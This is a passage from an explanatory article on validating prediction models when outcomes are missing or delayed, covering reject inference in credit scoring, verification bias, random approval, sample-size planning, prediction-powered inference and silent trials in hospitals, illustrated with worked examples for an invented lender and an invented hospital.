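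A proxy label that exists for everyone, such as default on another lender's loan, can provide evidence about people whose outcomes are missing. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the proxy matches the true outcome at the same rate among funded and unfunded applicants. Suppose the two disagree for 6% of the lender's borrowers, and 10% of unfunded applicants have defaulted elsewhere. Under the assumption, the two also disagree for 6% of unfunded applicants, so between 4% and 16% of them would default on the new loan. The rate is 4% if everyone in that 6% defaulted only elsewhere, and 16% if they would all default only on the new loan.

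Differences between decision-makers can also help if chance determines who handles which application. Suppose strict officers handle 7,500 of the lender's applicants, fund 20% of them and see 60 defaults. Lenient officers handle the other 2,500, fund 60% and see 90 defaults. The default rate among the lenient officers' applicants must be between 90 / 2,500, or 3.6%, and (90 + 1,000) / 2,500, or 43.6%, depending on how many of the 1,000 people they rejected would have defaulted. Because chance assigned the applicants, the same range applies to all 10,000. The range is still wide, but calculating it doesn't require guessing how risky rejected people are. Hospitals can use the weekday or shift on which a patient arrives in the same way, if patients who arrive at different times are equally ill.

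A range for default risk then becomes a range for the model's performance. For an average such as squared error, the validator calculates the worst case using whichever end of each applicant's range gives the worse result, and the best case using the other end. Sensitivity is harder because the assumed default risks affect both the number of defaulters the model catches and the total number of defaulters, so Rambachan and colleagues search over all the allowed combinations. If 30% of the lender's riskier group would default, and unfunded people in the safer group are between one and two times as risky as funded ones, the score identifies between 29% (300 of 1,050) and 40% (300 of 750) of defaulters.

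### Credit scores at a large Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The unfunded applications include some where the applicant declined the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor made a better one.

Researchers built one credit score from funded loans only and another that allowed for unfunded applicants being up to twice as likely to default as similar funded ones. If the bank lent only to the third of applicants rated least risky, switching scores would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

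The first score's AUC was 0.637 if funded and unfunded applicants with the same records were equally risky. If the unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as risky, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705, so the bank would not know whether the score was barely useful or moderately good.

A more robust finding was that the score's squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for the rest. This gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. But the two groups' errors, 0.169 and 0.136, are far larger than the 0.02 from predicting a 2% risk for everyone, which suggests that the score's probabilities were badly calibrated. A better score might not show the same gap. The original score's AUC hardly differed between the two income groups.

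### A test on randomly approved loans

*Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of loans that the lender approved without using a score, which nearly all studies of reject inference lack. The lender, Monedo, made small consumer loans in Spain, and three of the five researchers worked there at the time. The data covered 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones and 1,967 approved at random. Of the accepted borrowers, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of the random group.

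Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 66% of all applicants were bad payers, then between 73% and 84% of the rejected ones must have been, about twice the rate among accepted borrowers. The invented lender had to guess a ratio like this one.

Kozodoi and colleagues built a model on accepted loans, estimated its performance in four ways without using the random group, and compared the estimates with its actual performance on that group. The table shows the typical size of the error. The last column gives the error in estimating the share of bad payers among borrowers the model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

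| Method of estimation | AUC | Brier score | Bad payers among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted borrowers only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust | – | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Bayesian | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Reweighting did no better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants, because weights cannot add kinds of people the lender never accepted. The doubly robust estimate did worst on both measures it could provide. Its loss model had to handle 2,409 inputs with no examples of loans to rejected applicants. The estimate could not provide an AUC, which compares pairs of borrowers, because it adds up a separate loss for each loan.

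The Bayesian method fills in the missing outcomes many times over:

1. Combine accepted borrowers, whose outcomes are known, with rejected applicants from the same period.
2. Give each rejected applicant a probability of default, called the prior, from an existing score.
3. Draw a random outcome for each rejected applicant according to that probability.
4. Calculate the model's AUC, or any other measure, on everyone.
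5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the average stops changing.

For the result to be accurate, the prior has to rank the rejected applicants roughly correctly and have about the right average. The sample must also contain accepted and rejected applicants in their true proportions. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues made the prior less accurate by flipping labels at random or shifting its level. The estimates got worse but were still better than those based on accepted borrowers alone.

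The Bayesian method did worse in those simulations than on the Monedo data. The true share of bad payers among accepted applicants was about 21%, but testing on past borrowers gave an estimate of 1.4%. The Bayesian method cut the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9. Its estimates also got worse when the simulated lender overrode the score using a fact that the model lacked. Monedo's decisions were fully automated, so its outcomes were probably closer to missing at random than those of a lender with loan officers.

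The invented lender would have a weaker prior than Monedo did. Its imported score implies 600 defaults among the 7,000 unfunded applicants, which puts the default rate for the whole population at 7.5%. If its officers had turned away the riskiest people in the safer group, and those people were twice as likely to default as the score predicts, the true rate would be 10.5%. Redrawing the outcomes a million times would not reveal this error, because every draw uses the same score. The lender should repeat the calculation with the prior's odds raised and lowered, and report the range.

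Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random group to test whether reject inference improves models. A model that ignored rejected applicants had an AUC of 0.798. Reweighting, parcelling and a Heckman model each raised it to between 0.803 and 0.804, while labelling every rejected applicant as bad lowered it to 0.668. The researchers' own method, which labels only a few rejected applicants with confident predictions, reached 0.817.

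Better evaluation increased estimated returns more than better training did. Choosing the acceptance rate with the Bayesian method added up to an estimated 5.76 percentage points to the return on each dollar lent, compared with up to 2.07 for the paper's training method. These figures assume American loan sizes and interest rates, so they do not measure what Monedo would have earned. The comparison also comes from a single lender, with far more bad payers than a bank would tolerate.

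### Approving a small random share of applicants

A lender can replace the assumption with data by approving some applicants at random. Suppose the invented lender funds 300 of its 7,000 unfunded applicants, chosen by lottery, and 30 of them default. The estimated default rate for the 7,000 is then 10%, with a margin of error from about 7% to 14%, so the rate for all applicants is between 6% and 11%. That range is about as narrow as the one from assuming a ratio between one and three, but it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about the ratio.

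The cost depends on the loan. Suppose the lender earns $40 on each repaid loan of $500 and loses $460 on each default, so that it breaks even at its limit of 8% defaults. It loses $3,000 if 10% of the 300 borrowers default and $10,500 if 15% do. It can reduce the cost by lending to fewer of the applicants it thinks riskiest, for example 5% of unfunded applicants in the safer group and 1% in the riskier group. Each borrower would then represent 20 applicants in the safer group or 100 in the riskier group. But 1% of the riskier group is only ten people, too few to measure that group's default rate.

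Approving loans at random can also harm borrowers. At Monedo, about 1,300 of the 1,967 people with randomly approved loans fell three months behind, roughly 530 more than if the company had made the same number of loans to its usual borrowers. Missed payments can bring fees, debt collection and a worse credit record. The applicants asked for the loans, but they may have assumed from the approval that the lender thought they could afford them. Informed consent would require telling them that chance played a part in the decision.

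In many countries a lender must check that a borrower can afford the loan, so it cannot lend to people who fail that check. If the invented lender excludes its 1,000 riskiest applicants, it learns nothing about a tenth of its market, so the no-assumption range for the overall default rate stays at least ten percentage points wide. A lender can limit the harm by making loans smaller or waiving late fees, but people may repay these loans more reliably than the usual ones. Some people will decline the offer, and those who accept may be the ones with no other choice.

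The lottery's result must also be final. If officers can remove people who seem too risky, the sample again depends on their judgement, which is the problem the lottery was meant to solve.

### Testing a random share of low-risk patients

A hospital can do the same by offering the confirming test to a random share of the patients its model did not flag. The ethics differ because patients whose disease the test finds can benefit from treatment, and the harm falls mostly on healthy people who have an unnecessary procedure. A blood test or an extra scan may be acceptable, but an invasive test such as angiography usually would not be. In that case, the hospital might instead follow a random share of patients for a year to see who falls ill.

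In Cronin and Vickers' example, 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans had a biopsy. If doctors chose these 40 because of symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, which would make the corrected sensitivity of 57% too low. Choosing the 40 at random would avoid this bias.

Testing people at all levels of risk matters more than testing many people. In another of their simulations, 60% of people had the confirming test, but almost none of those with low scores did. The corrected AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.82, while the true value was 0.75. When only 10% had the test, spread fairly evenly over high and low scores, the range was 0.68 to 0.82.

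This still takes many tests when the disease is rare. Under prevalence shift, the invented hospital's model misses 40 sick patients among the 8,860 it does not flag. If the hospital tests 200 of the unflagged patients at random, it has about a 40% chance of finding none of the missed cases, and the Begg–Greenes correction would then give a sensitivity of 100%. Finding one case would lower the estimate to 78%, and finding two would lower it to 64%. Testing 2,000 patients would find about nine cases and put sensitivity between 68% and 90%.

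The hospital's requirement that at least 20% of flagged patients have the disease is much easier to check. Positive predictive value depends only on flagged patients, so the hospital can test a random sample of the 1,140 it flags and no one else.

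## Collecting a small number of true outcomes

A hospital can confirm some diagnoses by paying for extra tests, and a lender sees its first completed loans after a year. How many outcomes a validator needs depends on the question. To estimate a share p to within a margin m either way, with the usual 95% confidence, it takes:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 10 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62. All 62 must have the disease, so at 2% prevalence the invented hospital would have to test about 3,100 random patients to find them. Other questions take more or fewer tests:

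| Question | Margin | People who count | Random patients to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, about 80% | 10 points | 62 sick | 3,100 |
| Sensitivity, about 80% | 5 points | 246 sick | 12,300 |
| Specificity, about 90% | 5 points | 138 healthy | 141 |
| Positive predictive value, about 14% | 5 points | 185 flagged | 1,600 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number, and 12,300 is more patients than the hospital sees in a year.

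### The rule of 100 events

Many validation studies instead follow a rule of thumb and include at least 100 people with the outcome ("events") and 100 without it. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain*, on pain after a liver cancer treatment, still used the rule. It planned for 400 patients to get 100 events, because a quarter were expected to have the outcome.

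Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) tested the rule in *External validation of clinical prediction models* by simulating validation studies of many sizes. When half the patients had the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC was on average 0.14 wide with 100 events and 0.09 wide with 200. Narrowing it to 0.05 took at least 700 events.

Calibration needs even more. Snell and colleagues simulated validations of the blood-clot model that Debray and colleagues had used for their membership test, assuming its predictions were correct:

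| Events | Width of interval for AUC | Width for calibration slope | Width for observed / expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The true calibration slope was 1, but a typical study with 100 events could not distinguish it from 0.8, which would mean the model's predictions were clearly too extreme.

### Calculating the number for a particular model

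Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, replace the rule with a calculation:

1. State the outcome rate, AUC and calibration expected in the new place. The developers' figures are a reasonable start.
2. State how the predicted risks will be spread.
3. Choose how wide an interval is acceptable for each measure.
4. Calculate the number of people each measure requires, and take the largest.

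Step 2 is usually the hardest, but a validator who can already run the model on local people can calculate the spread from their scores. A free program, pmvalsampsize, does the remaining calculations.

Riley and colleagues apply the method to a model that predicts which Covid-19 inpatients will get worse, which happened to 43% of them. Estimating the AUC with a confidence interval 0.1 wide takes 347 patients, but estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide takes 949, of whom 408 get worse. Narrowing the slope's interval to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and make the plot of predicted against observed risk only slightly steadier. They therefore suggest simulating many such plots before collecting data, to check that the plots are steady enough near the thresholds doctors will use.

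Studies of rare outcomes need far more patients. *P-POSSUM Falls Short* uses the method to plan tests of a future model for ovarian cancer surgery. A study of deaths, which occur in 2% of patients, would need 18,839 people to estimate the ratio of observed to expected events with an interval 0.2 wide. A study of complications that affect half of patients would need about 400 people to estimate both that ratio and the AUC. The invented hospital also has a rate of 2%, so it would need nearly two years of patients.

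### Choosing patients by their scores

The hospital can learn more from the same number of tests by choosing patients according to the model's output. Suppose it confirms the diagnosis for 300 random flagged patients and 300 random unflagged ones. It should expect about 42 cases in the flagged group and one or two in the other. With one, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
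| Patients | 1,140 | 8,860 |
| Tested | 300 | 300 |
| Cases found | 42 | 1 |
| Patients each tested person represents | 3.8 | 29.5 |
| Estimated cases | 160 | 30 |

Positive predictive value is now easy to estimate. For the year's flagged patients, it is 42 / 300, or 14%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

The hospital tested a much larger share of flagged patients than of unflagged ones, so the raw counts overstate sensitivity at 42 of 43, or 98%. As with the lender's lottery, the hospital has to weight each tested person by the number of patients they represent (1 divided by their chance of selection). The weighted sensitivity is 160 / 190, or 84%.

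This figure depends on one person, as in the earlier example of testing 200 unflagged patients. The chance of finding no missed case is about one in four. If none is found, up to 1% of unflagged patients could still plausibly have the disease. At 1%, the model would have missed 88 people, and its sensitivity would be 65%.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold can reduce the typical error in the estimated number of missed cases, but taking too much of the sample from there can increase it. Suppose the 1,000 unflagged patients with the highest scores include 25 of the 40 missed cases. A simple random sample of 300 unflagged patients gives a typical error of 34. If the hospital instead tests 100 of the 1,000 and 200 of the rest, the error falls to 28. If it tests 200 of the 1,000 and 100 of the rest, the error rises to 35, because each case found among the rest would then count as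 79 missed cases.

### Active testing

Active testing extends the idea by choosing patients one at a time, favouring those for whom the model is probably wrong. In Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train a second model, called a surrogate, to estimate how likely the tested model is to be wrong about each person.
2. Pick a person at random, with a chance proportional to that estimate, and get the true label.
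3. Retrain the surrogate with the new label, and repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Average the errors, with weights that correct for the uneven choice.

If N is the number of people, M the number of labels, and q the chance of picking a given person at step m, the weight is:

weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

When every remaining person is equally likely, q is 1 / (N − m + 1) and the weight is 1.

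The hospital could use the source population's disease rates as a simple surrogate. Those rates imply that 53% of flags are wrong and 2.4% of unflagged patients are sick, so the method would be about 22 times as likely to pick any given flagged patient as any given unflagged one. At the first step, flagged patients would have a weight of 0.2 and unflagged patients a weight of 3.3. Of 600 labels, roughly 444 would go to flagged patients and 156 to unflagged ones.

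Without weights, the hospital would conclude that the model is wrong about 64% of patients, when the true figure is 10.2%. Weighting makes the estimate right on average, with a margin of about 1 point, compared with 2.4 points for 600 patients chosen at random. But this sample is suited only to estimating overall error. Testing 156 unflagged patients would probably find one missed case or none, so the estimate of sensitivity would be even less certain than before.

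The gain depends on the surrogate. Kossen and colleagues advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate unless computing power is scarce, because the surrogate's predictions would never differ from the model's. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* that ordinary active testing did worse than random sampling on two photo datasets, probably because the surrogate estimated the model's errors poorly.

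### Correcting many machine labels with a few true ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from cheap machine labels for everyone, such as a language model's reading of each patient's notes. The validator gets true labels for a random few and uses them to measure the average mistake:

estimate = average machine label over everyone + average of (true label − machine label) over the checked people

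Suppose the hospital applies the proxy from the earlier section, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, to its 1,140 flagged patients. The proxy marks 193 of them, or 16.9%, as sick. Doctors then diagnose a random 300 of these patients and find 42 sick, while the proxy marked 51 of the same 300. The proxy therefore overstates the rate by (51 − 42) / 300, or 3 points, and subtracting this from 16.9% gives an estimated positive predictive value of 13.9%. The margin of error is about 2.3 points, compared with 3.4 using the doctors' 300 diagnoses alone.

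The method's estimate is right on average however bad the machine labels are, and with enough true labels its 95% interval contains the truth about 95% of the time. The hospital doesn't have to assume any particular kind of shift, because the true labels are local. But it must choose the checked patients at random from the people it wants to know about, and it must not have trained the labelling program on those patients.

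Bad machine labels can still make the margin wider. In the earlier example of shared errors, doctors who had seen the flags recorded the disease in 650 flagged patients, although only 160 had it. The correction removes this error on average, but the margin is 4.8 points, wider than it would be without the records. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying every machine label by a number λ, chosen to make the margin as small as possible. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the true labels.

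Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for the saving. If the machine labels explain a share R² of the variation in the true outcome, the validator needs about that share fewer true labels, provided there are many more unlabelled people than labelled ones. They planned three studies, using part of each dataset to predict how many labels the rest would need:

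| What the study estimates | True labels alone | With machine predictions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of two cell types in the pancreas | 785 | 306 | 98% |
| Average blood pressure | 187 | 142 | 26% |
| Share of skin images that show melanoma | 1,334 | 1,296 | Under 5% |

The saving for the pancreas cells is less than 98% because the plan included only 500 unlabelled cells. The melanoma study is closest to the hospital's case, since only 1.8% of its images showed the disease. Its best model had an AUC of 0.83, but using it saved only 3% of the labels. By the same formula, the hospital's own flags explain about 10% of the variation in disease, so using them to estimate the disease rate would save about 60 labels in 600. Chen and colleagues warn that their formulas become unreliable with fewer than about 20 labels.

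### Combining the two methods

A validator can also prioritize people whose machine labels are uncertain when collecting true labels. If π is a person's chance of selection, f the machine label and y the true one, a checked person contributes f + (y − f) / π to the average and everyone else contributes f. The selection chance must not be too small, or a few patients could dominate the result. For example, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.3, a selection chance of 0.1 and a confirmed disease would contribute 7.3.

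In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn from the data how steeply the chance of labeling a case should rise with the model's uncertainty about it. They used chest X-rays to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients over and under 40. Their estimates were about as precise as those from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels used without model predictions.

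*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a budget between true labels and two machine labellers, one cheap and one expensive. Across 47 combinations of dataset, cost and budget, its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than those from true labels alone. Matching that width with randomly sampled true labels alone would take about 56% more of them. Ordinary prediction-powered inference with the cheap labeller gave intervals 5% wider than true labels alone.

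The comparison leaves out the labels the method needs for its initial setup. A hospital that can collect only a few hundred labels might use most of them on that step. The medical test used hospital records in which the researchers had planted errors, and the test closest to lending used data from a bank's marketing campaign. Brawand and colleagues did not test the method at a new institution.

These methods estimate averages, such as a disease rate or a positive predictive value, and do not directly give an AUC. *ssROC* (2023) estimates AUC for programs that identify diseases in health records, using a few true labels and many unlabelled records. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines the scores of several models and reports errors 5.1 times smaller than with labelled data alone, in tests that included healthcare. It models how scores and true outcomes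 occur together, so its accuracy depends on how well this joint model fits.

### Decisions that a few labels can support

The easiest decision is to reject a model that is far below the requirement. The hospital wants at least 20% of flagged patients to have the disease. If it tests 200 of them and finds only 28 cases, it can reject the model, because one that just met the requirement would produce 28 or fewer only about one time in 50.

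Accepting a model can take as few tests if it is well above the requirement. If the true value is 30%, 200 tests would give a lower limit of about 24%. If it is 22%, the hospital would need about 1,650 tests to be sure the model meets the requirement, which is more than the number of patients it flags in a year.

A few outcomes can also correct the average predicted risk. For a rare outcome, the uncertainty in the ratio of observed to expected events depends almost entirely on the number of observed events. With 25 events, the true ratio could differ from the observed one by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The factor falls to about 1.2 with 100 events and 1.1 with 400.

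By the end of month 14, the hypothetical lender should have about 500 completed loans. If 25 of them defaulted, the default rate would be 5%, with an uncertainty range of 3.4% to 7.4%, which is below the lender's 8% limit. A month earlier, with half as many loans, the range would still include 8%. Once it has the 500 outcomes, the lender can shift every prediction by the same constant so that the average prediction matches the observed default rate. These results apply only to the kind of people it lent to, and the range is too narrow if a good or bad economy affected all the loans together.

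The hospital can also use labels to move its threshold. Suppose it sorts the 1,140 flagged patients by score and tests 100 in each of three bands:

| Score band | Patients | Cases found in 100 tests | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 240 | 35 | 84 |
| Middle | 400 | 13 | 52 |
| Lowest | 500 | 5 | 25 |

If the hospital stops flagging the lowest band, about 21% of flagged patients will have the disease, just above the hospital's requirement. It will also miss about 25 more cases a year, lowering sensitivity from 80% to about 68%. The 21% estimate has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the new threshold might not meet the requirement.

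A threshold chosen this way also tends to look better than it is, because chance influenced the choice. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, warn that another sample from the same population would lead to a different threshold, and recommend considering a range of acceptable thresholds. The hospital should therefore choose its threshold by weighing the harms of missed cases against those of false alarms, and check it on newly tested patients before relying on it.

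### Questions that need more labels or more time

Small groups have too few cases to measure sensitivity precisely, however the hospital chooses whom to test. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 patients belong to one ethnic group, and 2% of that group have the disease. Testing all 1,000 would find 20 cases, so the group's sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Comparing two groups is harder because both figures are uncertain. With 62 sick people in each group, a 10-point difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance.

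Choosing more carefully whom to label can help a little. Ma and Candès's method accounts for the size of each age group in this choice, but it cannot increase the number of cases that occurred. Several hospitals could pool their cases, but only if the model performs similarly in each.

When outcomes take years to appear, validation requires a long wait as well as a large sample. Whittle and colleagues discuss a model that predicts whether a patient who has stopped treatment for a blood clot will have another within three years. Estimating its calibration slope to within about 0.2 either way takes 3,600 people, of whom about 365 would have a second clot. Estimating it to within 0.1 takes 14,250 people.

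Prediction-powered inference does not spare a lender the wait for loan outcomes either. The invented lender could treat early missed payments as machine labels and correct them with its first completed loans, but those loans all come from its first months of business, so they are not a random sample of its loans. If later customers are riskier, or if missed payments predict default differently for them, the correction will be wrong and the confidence interval will not account for the error.

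## Silent trials, staged rollout and approval

In a silent trial, an organisation runs the model on live cases but hides the output from decision-makers. It can collect local outcomes this way without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes. If the results are good enough, a few staff use the model while others review their decisions. The organisation then extends use in steps until all of it relies on the model, and it continues monitoring after that. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar sequence for models that help choose heart-rhythm drugs, with a randomised trial before routine use.

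For the invented hospital, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | What the hospital learns | Move on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, three months or more | Whether inputs arrive in time, how many patients the model flags, how many of those are sick | At least 20% of flagged patients have the disease | Inputs are missing, or the share is clearly below 20% |
| A few doctors, with a colleague reviewing each flag | How doctors respond, how much extra testing follows | Reviewers agree with most decisions and the laboratory can cope | A flag leads to serious harm, or doctors ignore most flags |
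| One department at a time | Whether patients do better than in departments still waiting | Doctors find the disease earlier, without more harm | Patients do worse than in the waiting departments |
| Whole hospital | Slow changes in patients, records and treatment | Use continues while every check stays within its limit | A check passes its limit and nobody can explain why |

The hospital should set these conditions before the silent trial starts, because staff who have spent months on a model may find reasons to excuse a poor result.

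### The hospital's first gate

During a three-month silent trial, the hospital sees about 2,500 patients. At a disease rate of 2%, about 50 of them are sick. If the source sensitivity and specificity hold, the model flags about 285 patients, including 40 of the sick ones. With only 50 sick patients, the sensitivity estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could easily fall anywhere from 69% to 91%. Even this imprecise estimate requires a confirmed diagnosis for all 50, and the hospital can find the ten the model missed only by testing the roughly 2,215 patients who were not flagged.

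Positive predictive value is easier to check. If the hospital tests the 285 flagged patients and finds 40 sick, the value is 14%, plus or minus 4 points. The model would then fail the gate at its original threshold.

The higher threshold from the previous section would have flagged about 160 of the 2,500 patients. Of these, 34 (21%) were sick, with a margin of error of 6 points. Even a full year of flagged patients would be too few to confirm a value this close to 20%, so the hospital has to decide in advance whether an estimate of 20% is enough. It probably is for the second stage, because a colleague reviews every flag then.

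If the hospital tests only flagged patients, doctors will soon realise that an unexpected test means a flag, and the trial will no longer be silent. The hospital can prevent this by giving the same test to an equal number of randomly chosen unflagged patients. Doctors should still receive the test results, because hiding a confirmed diagnosis would harm the patient.

Some faults show up before any outcomes are known. If the model flags 30% of patients in the first week instead of the expected 11%, or returns no score for half of all patients, the hospital should look for the cause before paying for any tests.

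### What silent trials have caught

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto of a model that reads ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys and predicts which ones will need surgery for a blockage. The model's AUC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original data. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients while clinicians treated them as usual. Its AUC on these patients was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney.

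The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to 0.85.

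The repair did not fix the threshold. The model now found 98% of blocked kidneys but cleared only 32% of the others, compared with 69% in the original test. The researchers then retrained it on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91, sensitivity 97% and specificity 54%. Although the trial included 711 kidney records, only 28 patients had a blocked kidney, which makes the result less certain. Silent testing exposed a fault that nobody had to guess in advance and that comparing patients' ages and sexes would not have revealed.

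Live data are often less complete than the old records developers test on. A British hospital trust compared two models that predict which surgical patients will need an intensive-care bed, one of which also used details from patients' assessments before surgery. According to *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed*, these details were often missing when the models ran live, apparently because they were added to the records later, and the model that used them lost more performance than the other.

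*DEPLOYR* (2023) describes another fault that silent running can reveal. Developers may have excluded patients for a reason known only after the prediction, such as going home the same day, but a live model has to score those patients too.

A validator can separate such data problems from real change by running the model twice on the same silent period. The first run uses the data as they arrived. The second uses the records once they are complete, extracted with the developers' method. Any difference between the runs comes from the data supply, because the patients are the same. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) uses this approach to divide the gap between old and live performance into change over time and change in how the hospital extracts and processes data.

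Most drops in performance are smaller than the one in Toronto. *From prediction to practice* reports that a model predicting missed MRI appointments had an AUC of 0.65 in validation and 0.61 in a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments. Its most useful input was the recorded reason for the appointment, which staff had become much less likely to leave blank. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes an AI agent that looks for side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. In a three-month silent test, it processed 884 notes and did worse than on older ones, matching human reviewers on severity in 62% of notes.

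Hospitals now run silent trials in many countries, but in very different ways. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running them, cites a review that found 75 in 16 countries. A review led by Adelaide University researchers found that some trials used measures of no clinical use and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a silent study usually qualifies for a quicker ethics review, but the ethics board must decide whether the system counts as a medical device.

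### Setting a threshold for tuberculosis X-rays

A silent run can also supply the data for choosing a threshold. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, used its silent phase to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety documents.

The method suits software that screens for tuberculosis. The software gives each X-ray a score, and the health programme decides which scores lead to a sputum test. Old lung scars, other lung diseases and a new version of the software can all change the scores, so a threshold from one country may be wrong in another. In a local threshold study, everyone in a sample has both an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever the score. Invented results for 1,000 people, 50 of them with tuberculosis, show the choice:

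| Threshold | People sent for a test | Cases found | Sensitivity | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 450 | 47 | 94% | 9.6 |
| 50 | 260 | 45 | 90% | 5.8 |
| 70 | 120 | 36 | 72% | 3.3 |

A laboratory that can handle 300 tests per 1,000 people would choose a threshold of 50. With 50 cases, the sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the programme had tested only people who scored above 50, verification bias would have hidden the five cases that the threshold missed.

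### Introducing a medical tool to some clinicians first

A silent trial cannot show what clinicians will do with a prediction. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Kenya, studied this with AI Consult. The tool uses a large language model to check what clinicians record during a visit and warns of possible mistakes with a coloured alert.

Penda first gave the tool to half of its clinicians, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, it ran in the background and logged the alerts it would have shown. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that this let Penda compare the two groups on visits that triggered an alert. During an introductory period, staff observing clinicians found that slow computer systems were delaying the alerts, a problem earlier testing had missed. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*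 gives the main results as 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who are trained practitioners but not physicians, to work with or without the tool at 16 clinics. They randomised officers because those who switched between the two conditions might carry over what they had learned from the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

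After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not establish a benefit to patients, although officers with the tool kept better notes. With fewer than 200 failures in all, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

The trial also suggests why good advice may not help much. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice behind the most serious alerts and judged 92% to be safe and appropriate and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, and the experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 72%. None of the 33 serious adverse events appeared to result from the tool.

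The invented hospital could randomise departments instead. In a stepped-wedge trial, every department starts without the model, and the hospital switches it on in one department at a time, in random order. Departments still waiting serve as the comparison, so a winter rise in illness affects both groups. With only four departments, a single unusual department could distort the result, so the hospital should treat the comparison mainly as a check for large harms.

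### Testing a credit score against current practice

The hypothetical lender can run its score silently while loan officers make the decisions. Within weeks it will know how many applicants the score would approve and how often the score and the officers disagree. Repayment outcomes will still arrive late, and only for applicants the officers approved.

The next stage in lending is usually a champion–challenger test, which compares the current method (the champion, here the officers' judgement) with the new score (the challenger). The lender uses the new score to decide on a random share of applicants and later compares defaults and profits under the two methods.

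The score and the loan officers make the same decision on most applicants, so their overall default rates can be close even when the loans they disagree on perform very differently. Suppose each would approve 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants, including 2,400 whom both approve. Borrowers approved by both default at 4%, those approved only by the score at 5%, and those approved only by the officers at 10%. The overall default rates are then 4.2% for the score and 5.2% for the officers. The lender would need about 7,000 loans from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting that one-point gap.

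If the lender compares only the loans on which the methods disagree, the comparison is 5% against 10%, and about 430 loans on each side are enough. It should therefore record both methods' decisions for every applicant and choose between them at random only when they differ. That would produce about 300 such loans a year on each side, so the lender would need about 17 months of applications, and 12 more months for the last loans to finish.

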